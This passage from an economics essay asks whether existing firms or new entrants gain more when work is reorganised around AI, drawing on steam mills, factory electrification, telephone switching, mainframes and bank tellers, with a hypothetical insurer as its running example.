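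Existing firms have an advantage in their customers, brand and distribution while most firms still sell to people. An incumbent can bundle a mediocre AI product with something its customers already use. Gil cites Microsoft, which used bundling to help Teams compete with Slack. Gil roughly estimates that incumbents captured nearly all the value from the AI of the 2010s, but that start-ups captured 60 or 70 percent of the value from the early internet, so the balance can differ a great deal between technologies. Customers, brand and distribution may also lose value later. Rothschild and colleagues imagine personal AI agents that compare offers and negotiate for their owners, so that firms compete less on visibility. A new insurer with low prices would then need less advertising.

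### Copying the start-up

These assets matter more when engineering is cheap. A large platform such as Google could watch for any start-up that earns money from software, have AI agents clone the product, and offer the clone to its existing customers. Until recently, doing this for every small competitor would have taken too much of its engineers' and managers' time to be worthwhile. Start-ups try to win customers before incumbents copy their products, and copying within days would leave them almost no time.

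The usual reply is that large companies are too bureaucratic to do this, because someone must choose which products to clone, get approval and decide what to do when a clone competes with the company's own products. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Gil found it striking that a start-up, OpenAI, still took the lead in selling access to such models. *Disruptive Timing* suggests that Google's delay may have been sensible, because an immediate switch from conventional search to AI answers would have cost tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars in profit. The paper acknowledges that an observer at the time can't tell whether an incumbent is being patient or is doomed.

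AI might also weaken bureaucracy. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg model firms whose members, human or AI, differ both in competence and in how well they coordinate. Larger firms can divide work more finely, but people lose more time and information in dealing with each other. In the paper's example, output per worker is highest at this size, where y is the members' average ability to coordinate:

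m* = 1.75 / (1 − y) − 1

The best firm size, m*, is 6 workers when y is 0.75, 16.5 when y is 0.9, and 174 when y is 0.99. When y is above 1, there is no limit, and a larger firm always produces more per worker. Greater competence has no effect on m*, and elsewhere in the model it can make firms smaller, because a manager can do more with AI agents. AI could therefore favour small firms until it coordinates well, and then very large ones.

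Imas and colleagues present these as scenarios rather than forecasts, and they think current AI still coordinates poorly. They cite a 2025 study in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks. Better coordination would not by itself remove an old firm's approval rules. The firm would still have to reorganise to let the agents bypass its committees. A clone also reproduces only what outsiders can see. Google could copy a new insurer's app in an afternoon and still not know which claims the insurer's agents pass to a person, or why.

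### Using AI to reorganise

Existing firms can also use AI to help them reorganise. Agents could interview staff and document how claims really move through the office. They could rewrite the old payment software and test the new version against years of past payments. They could also process every claim alongside the five desks for some months, so the insurer could compare decisions before relying on the agents.

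Running both systems would reduce the disruption that *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions* (Holmes, Levine and Schmitz, 2012) uses to explain why monopolies innovate less. A firm that adopts a new technology often has to cut output for a time, and loses the profit it would have made on those sales. Suppose this lost profit makes up 30 of the insurer's switching cost of 50, and running both systems halves it. Switching then costs 35 and leaves the insurer worth 105, compared with 100 for the old way. The insurer now reorganises without waiting for an entrant, as it would with any switching cost below 40.

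*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) presents a model in which the gain from reorganising changes in jumps as AI improves. One example has an easy step and a hard one. The firm uses no AI while AI succeeds at the easy step less than half the time. When the success rate on that step is between 50 and about 92 percent, AI helps with the easy step only. Above that, the firm hands both steps to AI, even though AI at first succeeds at the hard step only about 40 percent of the time. An existing firm that changes nothing through several AI releases may therefore be waiting for the next threshold.

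*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) includes one-off costs for moving from human teams to AI and for rebuilding the human teams later, but takes both costs as given. The cost of rebuilding is a reason to run human teams and AI side by side for a while before dismissing anyone.

An old insurer has experienced adjusters to learn from, which a new one may lack, but it would waste this advantage if it documented their work once and then let them all go. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) simulates firms that turn their experts' knowledge into instructions for AI. In the simulation, a shock in 2040 makes a quarter of the work unfamiliar again. A firm that keeps capturing its own staff's knowledge recovers 15 of the 25 percentage points within twelve years, while firms that don't capture it recover none of their firm-specific knowledge.

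AI that makes reorganisation cheaper doesn't automatically favour existing firms, because founders can use the same tools. If AI cut the cost of starting an insurer from 70 to 50, an entrant that expected to be worth 60 would now enter. AI that is especially good at work founders don't have to do, such as replacing forty-year-old software, would close more of the old insurer's gap with new firms than AI that makes all software cheaper.

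### When one side buys the other

In *Discontinuities, competition, and cooperation*, Cozzolino and Rothaermel predict that relations between incumbents and entrants will depend on whether the new technology still requires the incumbents' core knowledge and whether it still requires their complementary assets. If it requires neither, entrants compete with incumbents directly and may replace them. If the core knowledge is obsolete but the assets still matter, the two sides have something to trade, and incumbents tend to form alliances with entrants that can protect their ideas and acquire those that can't. The paper leaves these propositions for others to test. An incumbent that can copy an idea cheaply may also see no reason to pay for it.

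In the earlier example, where switching costs the incumbent 50 and the entrant is strong, the incumbent is worth 40 and the entrant 90 if they stay separate, for a total of 130. If buying the entrant lets the incumbent move its customers onto a working system for 20 instead of 50, the combined firm is worth 160, and any price between 90 and 120 leaves both sides better off. Investors who buy service firms to rebuild them around AI make the reverse trade, since they bring the design and want the customers.

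In theory, then, incumbents have the greatest advantage in businesses like insurance, where licences, capital and claims records remain scarce, provided they can switch cheaply enough to respond to entrants. Entrants have the advantage where customers can leave easily, generic assets are enough, and the incumbent would have to give up a profitable business to respond. These conditions fit an agency that writes product descriptions for online shops much better than they fit an insurer. An acquisition makes most sense when the entrant has a workflow that outsiders can't easily copy and the incumbent has customers who would take years to win.

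## What steam mills and electric factories show

In the last section's examples, the old insurer's fate depended largely on what it cost to switch. That cost is unknown for real insurers, but economists have estimated it for nineteenth-century American flour and lumber mills, whose owners had to decide whether to give up water power for steam. There is no comparable estimate for factories' later move from steam to electricity, but that move is more relevant to reorganisation, because factory owners gained little from electricity until they rearranged the work.

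### Mills that stayed on water

Steam mills and water mills made the same flour and lumber from the same materials, and they sold to the same local customers because both products were hard to transport far. This makes milling a good industry for studying who adopts a new technology. In *Gaining Steam*, Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025) digitised all known records of individual mills from the US Census of Manufactures for 1850, 1860, 1870 and 1880. This gave them about 80,000 observations, each of one mill in one census year, from 689 counties. They then matched mills by hand from one census to the next, using names, products and locations.

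Researchers isolated the effect of steam by comparing counties with different waterpower potential, which depends on how much water a county's rivers carry and how far the water falls. Where the potential was low, millers had to spend more on dams and millponds, so steam was more attractive. After adjusting for terrain, coal and access to markets, counties with one standard deviation less potential had 65 percent fewer water mills in 1850. Over the next decade, as steam engines improved, the number of mills grew 22 percent more in those counties and revenue grew 21 percent more. New mills opened at a 33 percent higher rate there, and existing mills had a 24 percent lower survival rate as steam mills pushed out older ones.

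In this study, an incumbent is any mill that also appeared in the previous census, so it may have opened long after steam engines went on sale. Entrants were about four times as likely to use steam as incumbents that had been running on water. As engines improved, the share using steam rose from 29 percent to about 47 percent among entrants, but only from 8 percent to about 12 percent among the water-powered incumbents, even though the larger incumbents stood to gain from steam.

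Hornbeck and colleagues then built a model of millers' decisions and fitted it to these patterns. They estimate that switching from water to steam cost a mill roughly two months of revenue. About 90 percent of this was money already sunk in water equipment, which was attached to the mill and hard to resell. The rest, about 1.4 percent of a year's sales, covers all other obstacles, including the work of conversion, trouble borrowing and the miller's habits. This split depends on the assumption that the water equipment had no resale value. If millers could sell some of it, the other obstacles must have been larger.

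The mills support claim (a) if it means only that incumbents changed slowly, but most incumbents seem to have stayed on water because they judged that a working dam was worth keeping. They also had very little to reorganise, because a steam engine supplies rotation just as a waterwheel does, and the milling process around it stayed largely the same. The study therefore measures the cost of giving up equipment, not the cost of changing people's roles and approvals. Branwen uses steam as one of the analogies for why AI may need new organisations, but in the mills, entrants led the change without any new kind of organisation.

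### Recurring lock-in

Lock-in means keeping an old method because of switching costs, when a firm starting today would choose the new one. Mills closed so often that lock-in should seemingly have disappeared, but water power lasted for decades because new millers kept choosing it. In every census, most mills had opened within the previous ten years, and only 2 percent of those active in 1880 had existed in 1850.

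Steam suited large mills much better than small ones. According to the model, it cut the cost of each additional unit of output by 9 percent but tripled the fixed costs of operating, and at first a steam engine cost 2.4 times as much to buy as water power.

Suppose a dam and wheel cost a miller $200 a year over their lifetime, and each barrel of flour costs $1 to make. Steam costs $500 a year, for the engine and someone to look after it, and 90 cents a barrel. A miller who already has a dam has paid for it, so only the cost per barrel counts in deciding whether to keep it. The yearly costs are then:

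| Barrels a year | Water, for a new miller | Water, for a miller with a dam | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $2,200 | $2,000 | $2,300 |
| 4,000 | $4,200 | $4,000 | $4,100 |
| 6,000 | $6,200 | $6,000 | $5,900 |

A new miller who expects to sell 2,000 barrels chooses water. If the business grows to 4,000 barrels, a newcomer of the same size would choose steam, but this miller already has a dam and stays on water. Abandoning the dam pays only above 5,000 barrels. A fall in the price of steam engines can also leave a miller on water when a newcomer would choose steam, even if sales don't grow.

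Hornbeck and colleagues call this recurring lock-in because some of each generation's entrants become the next generation's locked-in incumbents. The millers in their model make no mistakes. They foresee that they may get stuck with water power, but choose it anyway because it is cheaper while they are small.

The cost of switching from water power delayed the spread of steam considerably. In the model, steam reaches 30 percent of mills in 1854 if switching is free and in 1877 if it is impossible. The actual date was roughly halfway between. In 1850, a third of the mills that would have chosen steam if they were starting afresh were stuck with water. Even after steam engines stop improving, a sixth of such mills remain stuck in the model, because some small water-powered mills keep growing to a size at which steam would have been the better choice.

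Removing the old equipment once increases the use of steam only temporarily. Hornbeck and colleagues simulate a temporary scheme that lets millers sell their water equipment. The share of mills using steam doubles immediately, but within 15 years it returns to the level it would have reached without the scheme, as new small mills open using water power. The scheme still produces a net gain of about 11 percent of output in 1850, and almost all of the gain goes to customers. Its benefits exceed its costs only because each steam mill made other steam mills in the county more productive, probably by adding to local knowledge of how to install and run the engines.

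### Whether rented AI resembles steam

A new technology can also spread quickly despite the same switching costs. Hornbeck and colleagues simulate two technologies that would each end up with half the market. One, like steam, is expensive to install but cheap per unit, and the other is cheap to install but expensive per unit. When the technology that is expensive to install arrives in an economy that uses the other, it takes 16 years to reach 47 percent of firms. When the order is reversed, the technology that is cheap to install reaches 47 percent in its first year. Small entrants start with it at once, so they never get stuck with the old technology.

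They mention large language models and cloud computing as recent technologies that small firms can use without much fixed investment. This is clearly true of the models themselves. An insurer with fifty claims a month can pay for just enough AI to handle those claims, without an upfront investment like building a millpond for a water mill.

To redesign its claims office, an insurer has to decide which claims the agent may pay, connect it to the policy records, test it on past claims and set up the audit. Much of that work costs the same for fifty claims as for fifty thousand. Suppose it costs $500,000 a year and saves $40 a claim compared with clerks who use AI assistants. The insurer then needs 12,500 claims a year to break even. A smaller entrant would start with clerks and AI assistants, much as a small miller started with a waterwheel. Paying for AI by use makes a retrofit cheap for everyone,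 but a full redesign may still have large fixed costs, more like those of steam.

Such an entrant would get stuck only if it had sunk a lot of money in the old way of working. Unlike the cost of a dam, a clerk's wages are a monthly expense that ends when the insurer stops employing the clerk. The insurer can't recover what it spent on training, on software written for the five desks, and on the shared codes and rules described in the earlier section on reorganising. If these costs are small, the entrant can switch as soon as it has enough claims. If AI agents also make the design work cheap, even a tiny insurer could start with the redesigned office, and recurring lock-in would hardly arise.

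### From one engine to a motor on every machine

Factories had much more to rearrange than mills did. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how, until late in the nineteenth century, a single steam engine or waterwheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every factory floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, so a half-finished part might travel back and forth across the building. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop every machine in a room.

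Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. They began by replacing steam engines with electric motors. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors sat in the basement near the steam engines they replaced, and one drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. This was a retrofit, like giving an AI assistant to each of the insurer's five desks. It made sense where electricity could bring in cheap power from a distant river, but it didn't change the layout or the work.

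In the 1890s, some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors serving perhaps 40 separate shops. Manufacturers could shut down one group while the others ran, put related machines together, and build factories in shapes that a single line of shafts would have made impractical. In 1897, for example, the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building.

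Engineers initially sold these systems on their fuel savings, typically 20 to 25 percent of the coal. But energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a product, so cutting the coal bill by a quarter reduced that cost by less than 1 percent.

The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work. Removing the shafts also made room for proper lighting and for overhead cranes that could carry heavy parts anywhere in the building. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 and found that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same machinery, floor space and number of workers. These reports came from people who had already converted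 and were pleased with the result, so they may overstate the typical gain. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed the motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the shafts.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that unit drive made it practical to build single-storey factories where materials moved through in a line. The buildings could also be lighter, because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts.

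In 1899, electricity drove less than 5 percent of factory machinery, measured by power capacity. Devine puts the share at 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. These figures include motors turning old shafts, so they overstate how many factories had reorganised. Devine infers from textbooks, engineers' debates and the design of machine tools that unit drive became the usual form only after the First World War.

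By 1919 over half of the capacity in American manufacturing was already electric, but most of the improvement in productivity was still to come, so adoption figures alone would have been a poor basis for forecasting it. David and Wright measure total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. It had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth was faster than in the previous decade in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

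### Why the gains took so long

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David, in *Computer and Dynamo*, replied that people in 1900 might well have said the same about dynamos, the generators that supplied electric power. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 article that is his best-known version of the argument, attributes the slow electrification of factories to the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" designed for water and steam (quoted in Pethokoukis 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*).

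A factory owner reasons much as the miller did. Suppose an old factory makes a product for $80 per unit, and an electric one would make it for $60 plus $30 to pay for the new building and machines. The owner of the old factory keeps it, because $80 is less than $90. But an owner who needs more capacity has to pay for a new building and machines either way, so the electric factory's $90 compares with $110 for another factory of the old kind, and the owner builds the electric one. New designs therefore spread as demand grows and old buildings wear out. This is why David and Wright stress the favourable investment climate of the 1920s, when firms were building many new plants.

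Factories had other reasons to wait besides their old buildings. In 1909, manufacturers generated the electricity for 64 percent of the motor capacity in their factories. Utilities became the main source over the next ten years, and their prices fell substantially in real terms from about 1914 to 1917. Machine tools also needed redesigning. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their models to take a motor. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer thought it hard to say whether group or unit drive was better without knowing a factory's operating conditions. David also points out in his 1990 article that people had to work out the details for many kinds of factory in many places, which gradually trained architects and engineers to do it.

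An owner who kept the line shafts in 1905 may therefore have made a sound decision, given the motors, tools and power prices of the time. Keeping them was harder to justify by the mid-1920s, but some older plants still used electric motors to turn their line shafts until the 1960s, including a shoe factory in Maine that did so until 1962.

Electricity was only one cause of the surge of the 1920s. European immigration to the United States had averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914, until war and then legislation ended it. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to economise on labour and keep experienced workers. David and Wright think that this change in the labour market and the new factory designs reinforced each other.

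Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, compared with 0.6 percent before the First World War. This acceleration was clear but much smaller than the American one. Britain had a different labour market, weaker technical schooling and a depressed export trade, so the comparison can't isolate any one cause. But it suggests that installing the technology quickly doesn't guarantee a large gain. It also shows that latecomers can catch up fast by adopting a mature design, which would help incumbent firms as much as countries.

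### New plants and new firms

David's argument explains why manufacturers had to build new plants, but not why new firms had to build them. An existing company could build an electric factory on a new site, keep its managers and customers, and close the old factory when it wore out. If most electric factories were built this way, electrification is a precedent for existing companies starting over with new plants, and it gives little support to the claim that new firms have to replace them.

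Comparing old companies' new plants with those of new companies would also help to identify the obstacle. An old company that builds on an empty field leaves its shafts behind but keeps its rules, committees and private language. If old companies ran their new plants as well as new companies did, the shafts were probably the main problem. If they built the same plants but got less out of them, explanations based on codes and accumulated rules would look stronger.

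The evidence on who built the plants is thin. Devine notes that nobody ever collected comprehensive data on which drive systems factories used, let alone on how old the firms that owned them were. The surviving evidence is mostly examples, and many of these are old organisations. The Baldwin Locomotive Works, the Government Printing Office and the Scovill Manufacturing Company of Waterbury, Connecticut, all predated factory motors by decades. Scovill switched to unit drive mainly because shafts made it hard to expand. These examples show that incumbents could reorganise, and sometimes did so early, but not how common that was, because engineers' meetings and trade journals were more likely to discuss a famous locomotive works than a new workshop with six employees.

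Devine also reports some evidence on the other side. Utilities found it harder to sell to manufacturers that already generated their own electricity than to those putting up new buildings, and in some places small manufacturers were the main source of growing demand. However, many of these small firms already existed and had rented floor space and shaft power in other people's buildings before they became electricity customers.

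The most suggestive single case is Ford, which was only about a decade old when it developed its assembly line at Highland Park, Michigan, just before the First World War. The plant used both group and unit drive. An entrant had found an important part of the new design first, as claim (b) predicts. But Ford deliberately publicised its methods, and David and Wright report that the methods spread rapidly and widely in the 1920s. Other manufacturers could copy them without Ford entering their industries.

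*General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2003) finds that start-ups, business closures and investment by new firms relative to incumbents were all higher while electricity and then information technology were spreading through the American economy than in the years between. This fits a larger role for new firms, but it doesn't show that they had better-organised factories than incumbents or that they were founded because of electricity. A booming stock market or a new product such as the car could produce the same pattern.

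The same ambiguity affects the steam study, though probably less. The census recorded mills, so a miller who closed a water mill and opened a steam mill under another name would count as one exit and one entry. Matching by name and place would link the two mills if the owner had kept the name. The ambiguity matters much more for factories, because a single company might own several plants.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

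The dynamo analogy is popular partly because people can use it to excuse disappointing results. Pethokoukis applied it to ChatGPT in January 2023, two months after the product's release. David was more cautious. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) accepts that the history of electricity was a good reason in 1990 not to give up on computers yet. But he denies that it could predict a later surge or how fast computers would spread, since both depended on decisions people had not yet made. An analogy that allows for a long delay is also hard to refute while the delay lasts. If an insurer reports no gain from AI for ten years, it might still be early in the transition, or it might have bought something that doesn't work.

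Jack Triplett, an economist, objected in 1998 that computer prices had fallen so much faster than electricity prices that the old timetable was irrelevant. David answered with an estimate that the price of computer services, including hardware and software, fell by 7.9 percent a year from 1987 to 1993. The price of electric power fell by 7 percent a year from 1899 to 1948, and by 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. But Jovanovic and Rousseau estimated that the price of information technology fell at least 100 times as much as that of electricity. David has a stronger reply that holds whichever estimate is better. He argued that the pace of adoption depended on how hard it was to change everything around the new machines, because using electric motors would have required a new factory even if the motors had been free.

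That reply raises a harder problem for the analogy with AI. David's explanation for the delay relies on buildings and machines that last for decades, and an insurance office has little of either. If factories changed slowly because their old buildings and machines still worked, offices should change much faster. The analogy still holds if staff, software and approval rules are as expensive to abandon as a building full of shafts. They may be, but the history of electricity provides no evidence for this, because nobody has separated the cost of scrapping the shafts from the cost of retraining the workers.

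AI is also improving faster than motors did. By the 1920s, a manufacturer could design a factory around unit drive and expect the design to last. An insurer that spends a year building checks around the weaknesses of one agent may find that its successor has different ones. Even a company with no attachment to its old methods therefore has a reason to delay a full redesign, and a start-up has to take the same risk. Unlike a motor, though, an AI agent might help to plan the new workplace. Some early electricity customers got help from their supplier. From 1905, the Detroit Edison Company lent manufacturers motors and did the engineering and installation for free.

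Electrification is an awkward precedent for replacing human work. By Devine's figures, American factories produced 64 percent more in 1929 than in 1919 with about 5 percent fewer hours of labour. Each unit of output took 42 percent less labour, but the factories sold so much more that total hours barely fell. Carmakers can sell many more cars when they lower prices, but an insurer that halves the labour in a claim won't have twice as many car accidents to handle. Unless it takes customers from its rivals, most of the saving would come from employing fewer adjusters.

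## What telephone exchanges, office computers and bank branches show

Factory owners kept their line shafts partly because the shafts still worked, a reason that doesn't apply to an insurance office, which has no such machinery. Telephone exchanges, corporate computer departments and bank branches are more like an insurance office than factories are, because much of their work consisted of taking requests, checking records and passing information on.

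### Replacing telephone operators

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. The company replaced its last local operators in 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses company archives, newspapers and census records to examine why the change took so long.

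Operators once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce. A caller in a large city gave the operator the name of an exchange and a four-digit number, and the operator connected the call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Operators also timed calls, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped callers who had trouble getting through. AT&T designed its telephones, directories, buildings and prices on the assumption that an operator would handle every call.

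Dialling therefore required changes almost everywhere. Callers could not dial the name of an exchange on a dial with only numbers, so AT&T added letters and used the start of each name as a code. It had to issue new telephones and directories, rewire exchanges or put up new buildings, and teach customers to dial. It also needed other ways to time calls and handle emergencies, equipment to link automatic exchanges with manual ones, and regulators' approval to change its prices.

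Feigenbaum and Gross model this as a firm in which one task, connecting calls, is part of every other activity. The cost of an activity is:

g = 1 − (α/2)k − βs

Here k is how many of the activity's two tasks (its own and the shared one) are automated, and α is the saving from automating both. If both tasks are manual or both are automated, s is 1 and the firm saves a further β. Otherwise s is 0. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.15, an activity costs 0.85 when both tasks are manual, 0.90 when the firm automates only the shared task, and 0.65 when it automates both. A firm with ten such activities that automated only the shared task, switching, would raise the cost of all ten. To get the full saving, it would have to pay to automate eleven tasks: switching and each activity's own task.

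These connections explain only part of the ninety years. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. The machines matched operators for speed and accuracy only in the late 1910s, and in 1917 AT&T began recommending them for large cities. Dial service reached 32 percent of its telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. AT&T developed the switches and the rest of the business together, so the archives don't show how much sooner it could have started if the switches had been ready before the rest of the business.

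Most of the delay after 1919 came from small exchanges, where automation saved little. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have about a billion and 1,000 have only half a million. Manual switching became very difficult in big cities but worked well enough in small towns. By 1940, 98 percent of the fifty largest cities in the study had at least some automatic service, compared with 7 percent of those outside the top 500. Keeping operators at an exchange as late as 1950 could therefore have been a sensible choice.

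AT&T's engineers predicted in 1917 that automatic switching would reduce the need for operators by 70 to 80 percent, but Feigenbaum and Gross find that in cities of up to 100,000 people, the change to dial cut the number of operators by a third to a half. The remaining operators handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and the companies hired more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers. Employment in the whole industry rose from about 263,000 in 1917 to 375,000 in 1927, as the number of calls grew by 45 percent.

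Weak competition may not fully explain why AT&T was slow to automate. The company had few close rivals for most of this period, and a 1913 settlement with the Justice Department effectively made it a regulated monopoly. But it could use spending on equipment to justify higher prices, so it had a reason to buy automatic switches. Its growth also put it under pressure to automate. In an internal memo in 1930, AT&T warned that it would soon need most of the young women in American cities as operators. Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges, and Australia from 1912 to 1991, but the state owned both networks, so they can't show whether competition would have made automation faster.

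Smaller American telephone companies adopted Strowger's switch before AT&T. Thousands of them had entered the industry after the original Bell patents expired in 1894, and some used the switch in rural exchanges that couldn't easily staff a switchboard day and night. This fits claim (b), that entrants reach the better design first, although the switch suited their small exchanges for a different reason than it later suited AT&T's large ones. Claim (c), that entrants displace incumbents, fails here. AT&T studied the independents' exchanges, bought some of the companies and refused to connect its customers to those outside its network. Its share of American telephones rose from 51 percent in 1907 to 79 percent in 1932.

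AI has one clear advantage over Strowger's switch, which is that it can deal with customers in the way they are used to. An insurer's AI agent can take an accident report over an ordinary telephone, so the insurer doesn't have to issue new handsets or teach policyholders a code. But connecting the agent to payments, audits and regulators is closer to what AT&T had to do.

### Inventing the use of a computer

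A company that buys a computer still has to work out who will enter the data, which decisions will depend on it and which jobs will change. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, call this co-invention, meaning that users invent new processes around the technology they buy. For the insurer, co-invention would include deciding which claims an agent may pay and how to audit them, and much of that work depends on how each office operates.

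Bresnahan and Greenstein studied the move away from mainframes, the large central computers that ran payrolls, reservations and bank accounts. In the late 1980s, companies began to replace them with client/server systems, in which desktop computers share the work with smaller central machines called servers. The trade press expected the change to be quick, because the new systems were supposed to be easier to use.

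The data covered 12,545 American sites that had a mainframe in 1989. By the end of 1994, about 60 percent had added server-type machines, or 42 percent by a stricter definition. Only 1,857 sites, or 15 percent, had removed their last mainframe, though the true share could be somewhat higher because some sites dropped out of the surveys early. Many companies put new applications on servers and left the old ones on mainframes, much as manufacturers adopted electric drive when they built new plants. Total mainframe capacity grew throughout the period.

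Bresnahan and Greenstein conclude that co-invention was the main obstacle to moving off the old systems, because complicated and unusual applications were the hardest to rebuild. They reject three other explanations of who moved first. If frustration with the old systems had driven the move, sites with complicated applications should have led. If suppliers had trapped their customers, sites that relied on a supplier's proprietary software should have moved last. If computer departments had been protecting their own jobs, the most powerful departments should have held up the change.

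This is good evidence that incumbents can be slow even when neither suppliers nor staff are blocking change. But a site with complicated applications, such as an airline's reservation office, also loses more if a new system fails. Some sites ran the old and new systems side by side for months to guard against this, so part of the delay was a sensible precaution. The data also exclude sites that never had a mainframe, so they can't show whether new firms used client/server systems better.

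### Computers with and without reorganisation

Companies that did this extra work seem to have gained from it. In *Beyond Computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2012) review studies of mostly large American firms in the late 1980s and 1990s. One of their studies compared changes in computer investment with changes in productivity at more than 600 firms from 1987 to 1994. The benefits of computers roughly equalled their costs over one year, but the measured benefits were two to eight times as large over longer periods. They suggest that the short-term figure reflects the computers alone, while the longer-term one also includes the reorganisation that followed. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) find early losses and later gains from AI in manufacturing (discussed in a later section).

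A survey of about 400 large firms measured organisation more directly. Firms in the top half for both computer investment and decentralisation (giving more decisions to individuals and teams) were on average 5 percent more productive than firms in the top half for only one. This may be because well-run firms do more of both, and another study that Brynjolfsson and Hitt cited found that factories with advanced technology had often been more productive before they installed it. But the surveyed firms were established ones, so if the combination did raise productivity, incumbents were able to achieve it.

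One of their cases shows how hard such a change could be. A large maker of medical products, which they call MacroMed, bought computer-controlled machines to offer more variety. It also abolished piece rates and let workers schedule the machines. The workers weren't trying to sabotage the change, but they kept following the old rule that a machine should never stop for a change of product, and so made the flexible new machines behave much like the old ones.

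MacroMed eventually moved the equipment to a new site and staffed it with young employees who knew little about the old methods. Productivity rose so much that managers had the factory windows painted black so competitors couldn't look in. The old habits had been the obstacle, since the same machines worked well with different people. MacroMed needed a separate unit to get rid of those habits, but not a new company.

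The hospital supplier Baxter reorganised gradually. It began with a retrofit, an electronic ordering system meant to save its sales staff from writing out orders by hand, which cost $25 to $35 per order. The system also gave Baxter data on what hospitals had in stock, so the company started designing their stockrooms and replenishing their supplies automatically. The system cost $30 million to set up and about $3 million a year to run, and it saved $10 million to $15 million a year. A retrofit can lead to reorganisation when it reveals something useful about the work. An AI assistant at each of the insurer's five desks might lead to reorganisation if it recorded how long files waited between desks.

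### Reengineering and its failure rate

In 1990 the management writer Michael Hammer promoted similar ideas under the slogan "Don't Automate, Obliterate". Advocates of business process reengineering, as the movement became known, told companies to stop using computers to speed up old procedures and instead redesign each process from the beginning, eliminating unnecessary steps and hand-offs. They told companies to expect dramatic improvements in cost and speed. The redesigned claims office closely resembles what Hammer had in mind, and he was advising existing companies.

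In *Reengineering the Corporation*, their 1993 book advocating reengineering, Hammer and James Champy estimated that 50 to 70 percent of companies that tried it did not achieve the dramatic results they intended. This is the source of the common claim that 70 percent of reengineering projects failed. They called the estimate "unscientific", and it did not come from a survey or a defined sample. It would count a company as a failure if it hoped to cut costs by half but cut them by a fifth.

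The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often incumbents can redesign their work around AI. It also provides no comparison with new firms, many of which fail too. Some of the failures may have happened because firms made only some of the complementary changes needed. Brynjolfsson and Hitt suggest this is one reason many large computer projects fail, but they don't estimate how many do.

The US Internal Revenue Service is a better-documented example of a full redesign. In the 1960s it began replacing manual processing of tax returns with computers. Feigenbaum and Gross describe how it introduced a new system for identifying taxpayers, moved work from local branches to central offices and reviewed its whole organisation. The agency had no competitors, but the number of returns and the complexity of the tax code had grown until manual methods could hardly cope, much as growth had overloaded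 AT&T's switchboards.

### Cash machines and telephones in the pocket

Cash machines are a popular example of automation that didn't destroy jobs. Econlife (2015) reports that the number of cash machines in the United States grew from 60,000 in 1985 to 352,000 in 2002, while the number of bank tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000. The machines took over one of the tellers' main tasks, but tellers still served customers in other ways and increasingly sold them the bank's products. A bank that needs fewer tellers in each branch can also afford to open more branches. If each branch needs a third fewer tellers and banks open 50% more branches, the total number of tellers stays the same.

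Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, argues that teller jobs declined once customers could bank on their phones. A cash machine automated a task inside the branch, whereas a phone gave customers less reason to visit the branch. According to Romero (2026), in *How AI Will Erase Entire Industries Without Automating Them*, Oks is a researcher at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and reports that Bank of America closed 40 percent of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

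Estimates of the number of bank tellers in 2010 differ widely. The University of Michigan's Ford School gives about 600,000, up from just under 300,000 in 1970, while Oks gives 332,000. Oks counts only full-time tellers, so part-time work probably explains most of the gap. Comparing Oks's figure with the 527,000 tellers of 2002 would wrongly suggest that teller employment collapsed.

The timing is also less neat than the title of Oks's essay suggests. Brookings reports that the United States had slightly more bank branches in 2017 than in 2007, the year Apple introduced the iPhone. The Bank of America figures start in 2008, during a financial crisis that gave banks other reasons to cut costs. Phone banking also depended partly on the Check 21 Act of 2003, which, according to Brookings, helped make it possible to deposit cheques by phone. The iPhone may well have been the most important cause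 of later closures, but the figures for one bank can't establish that.

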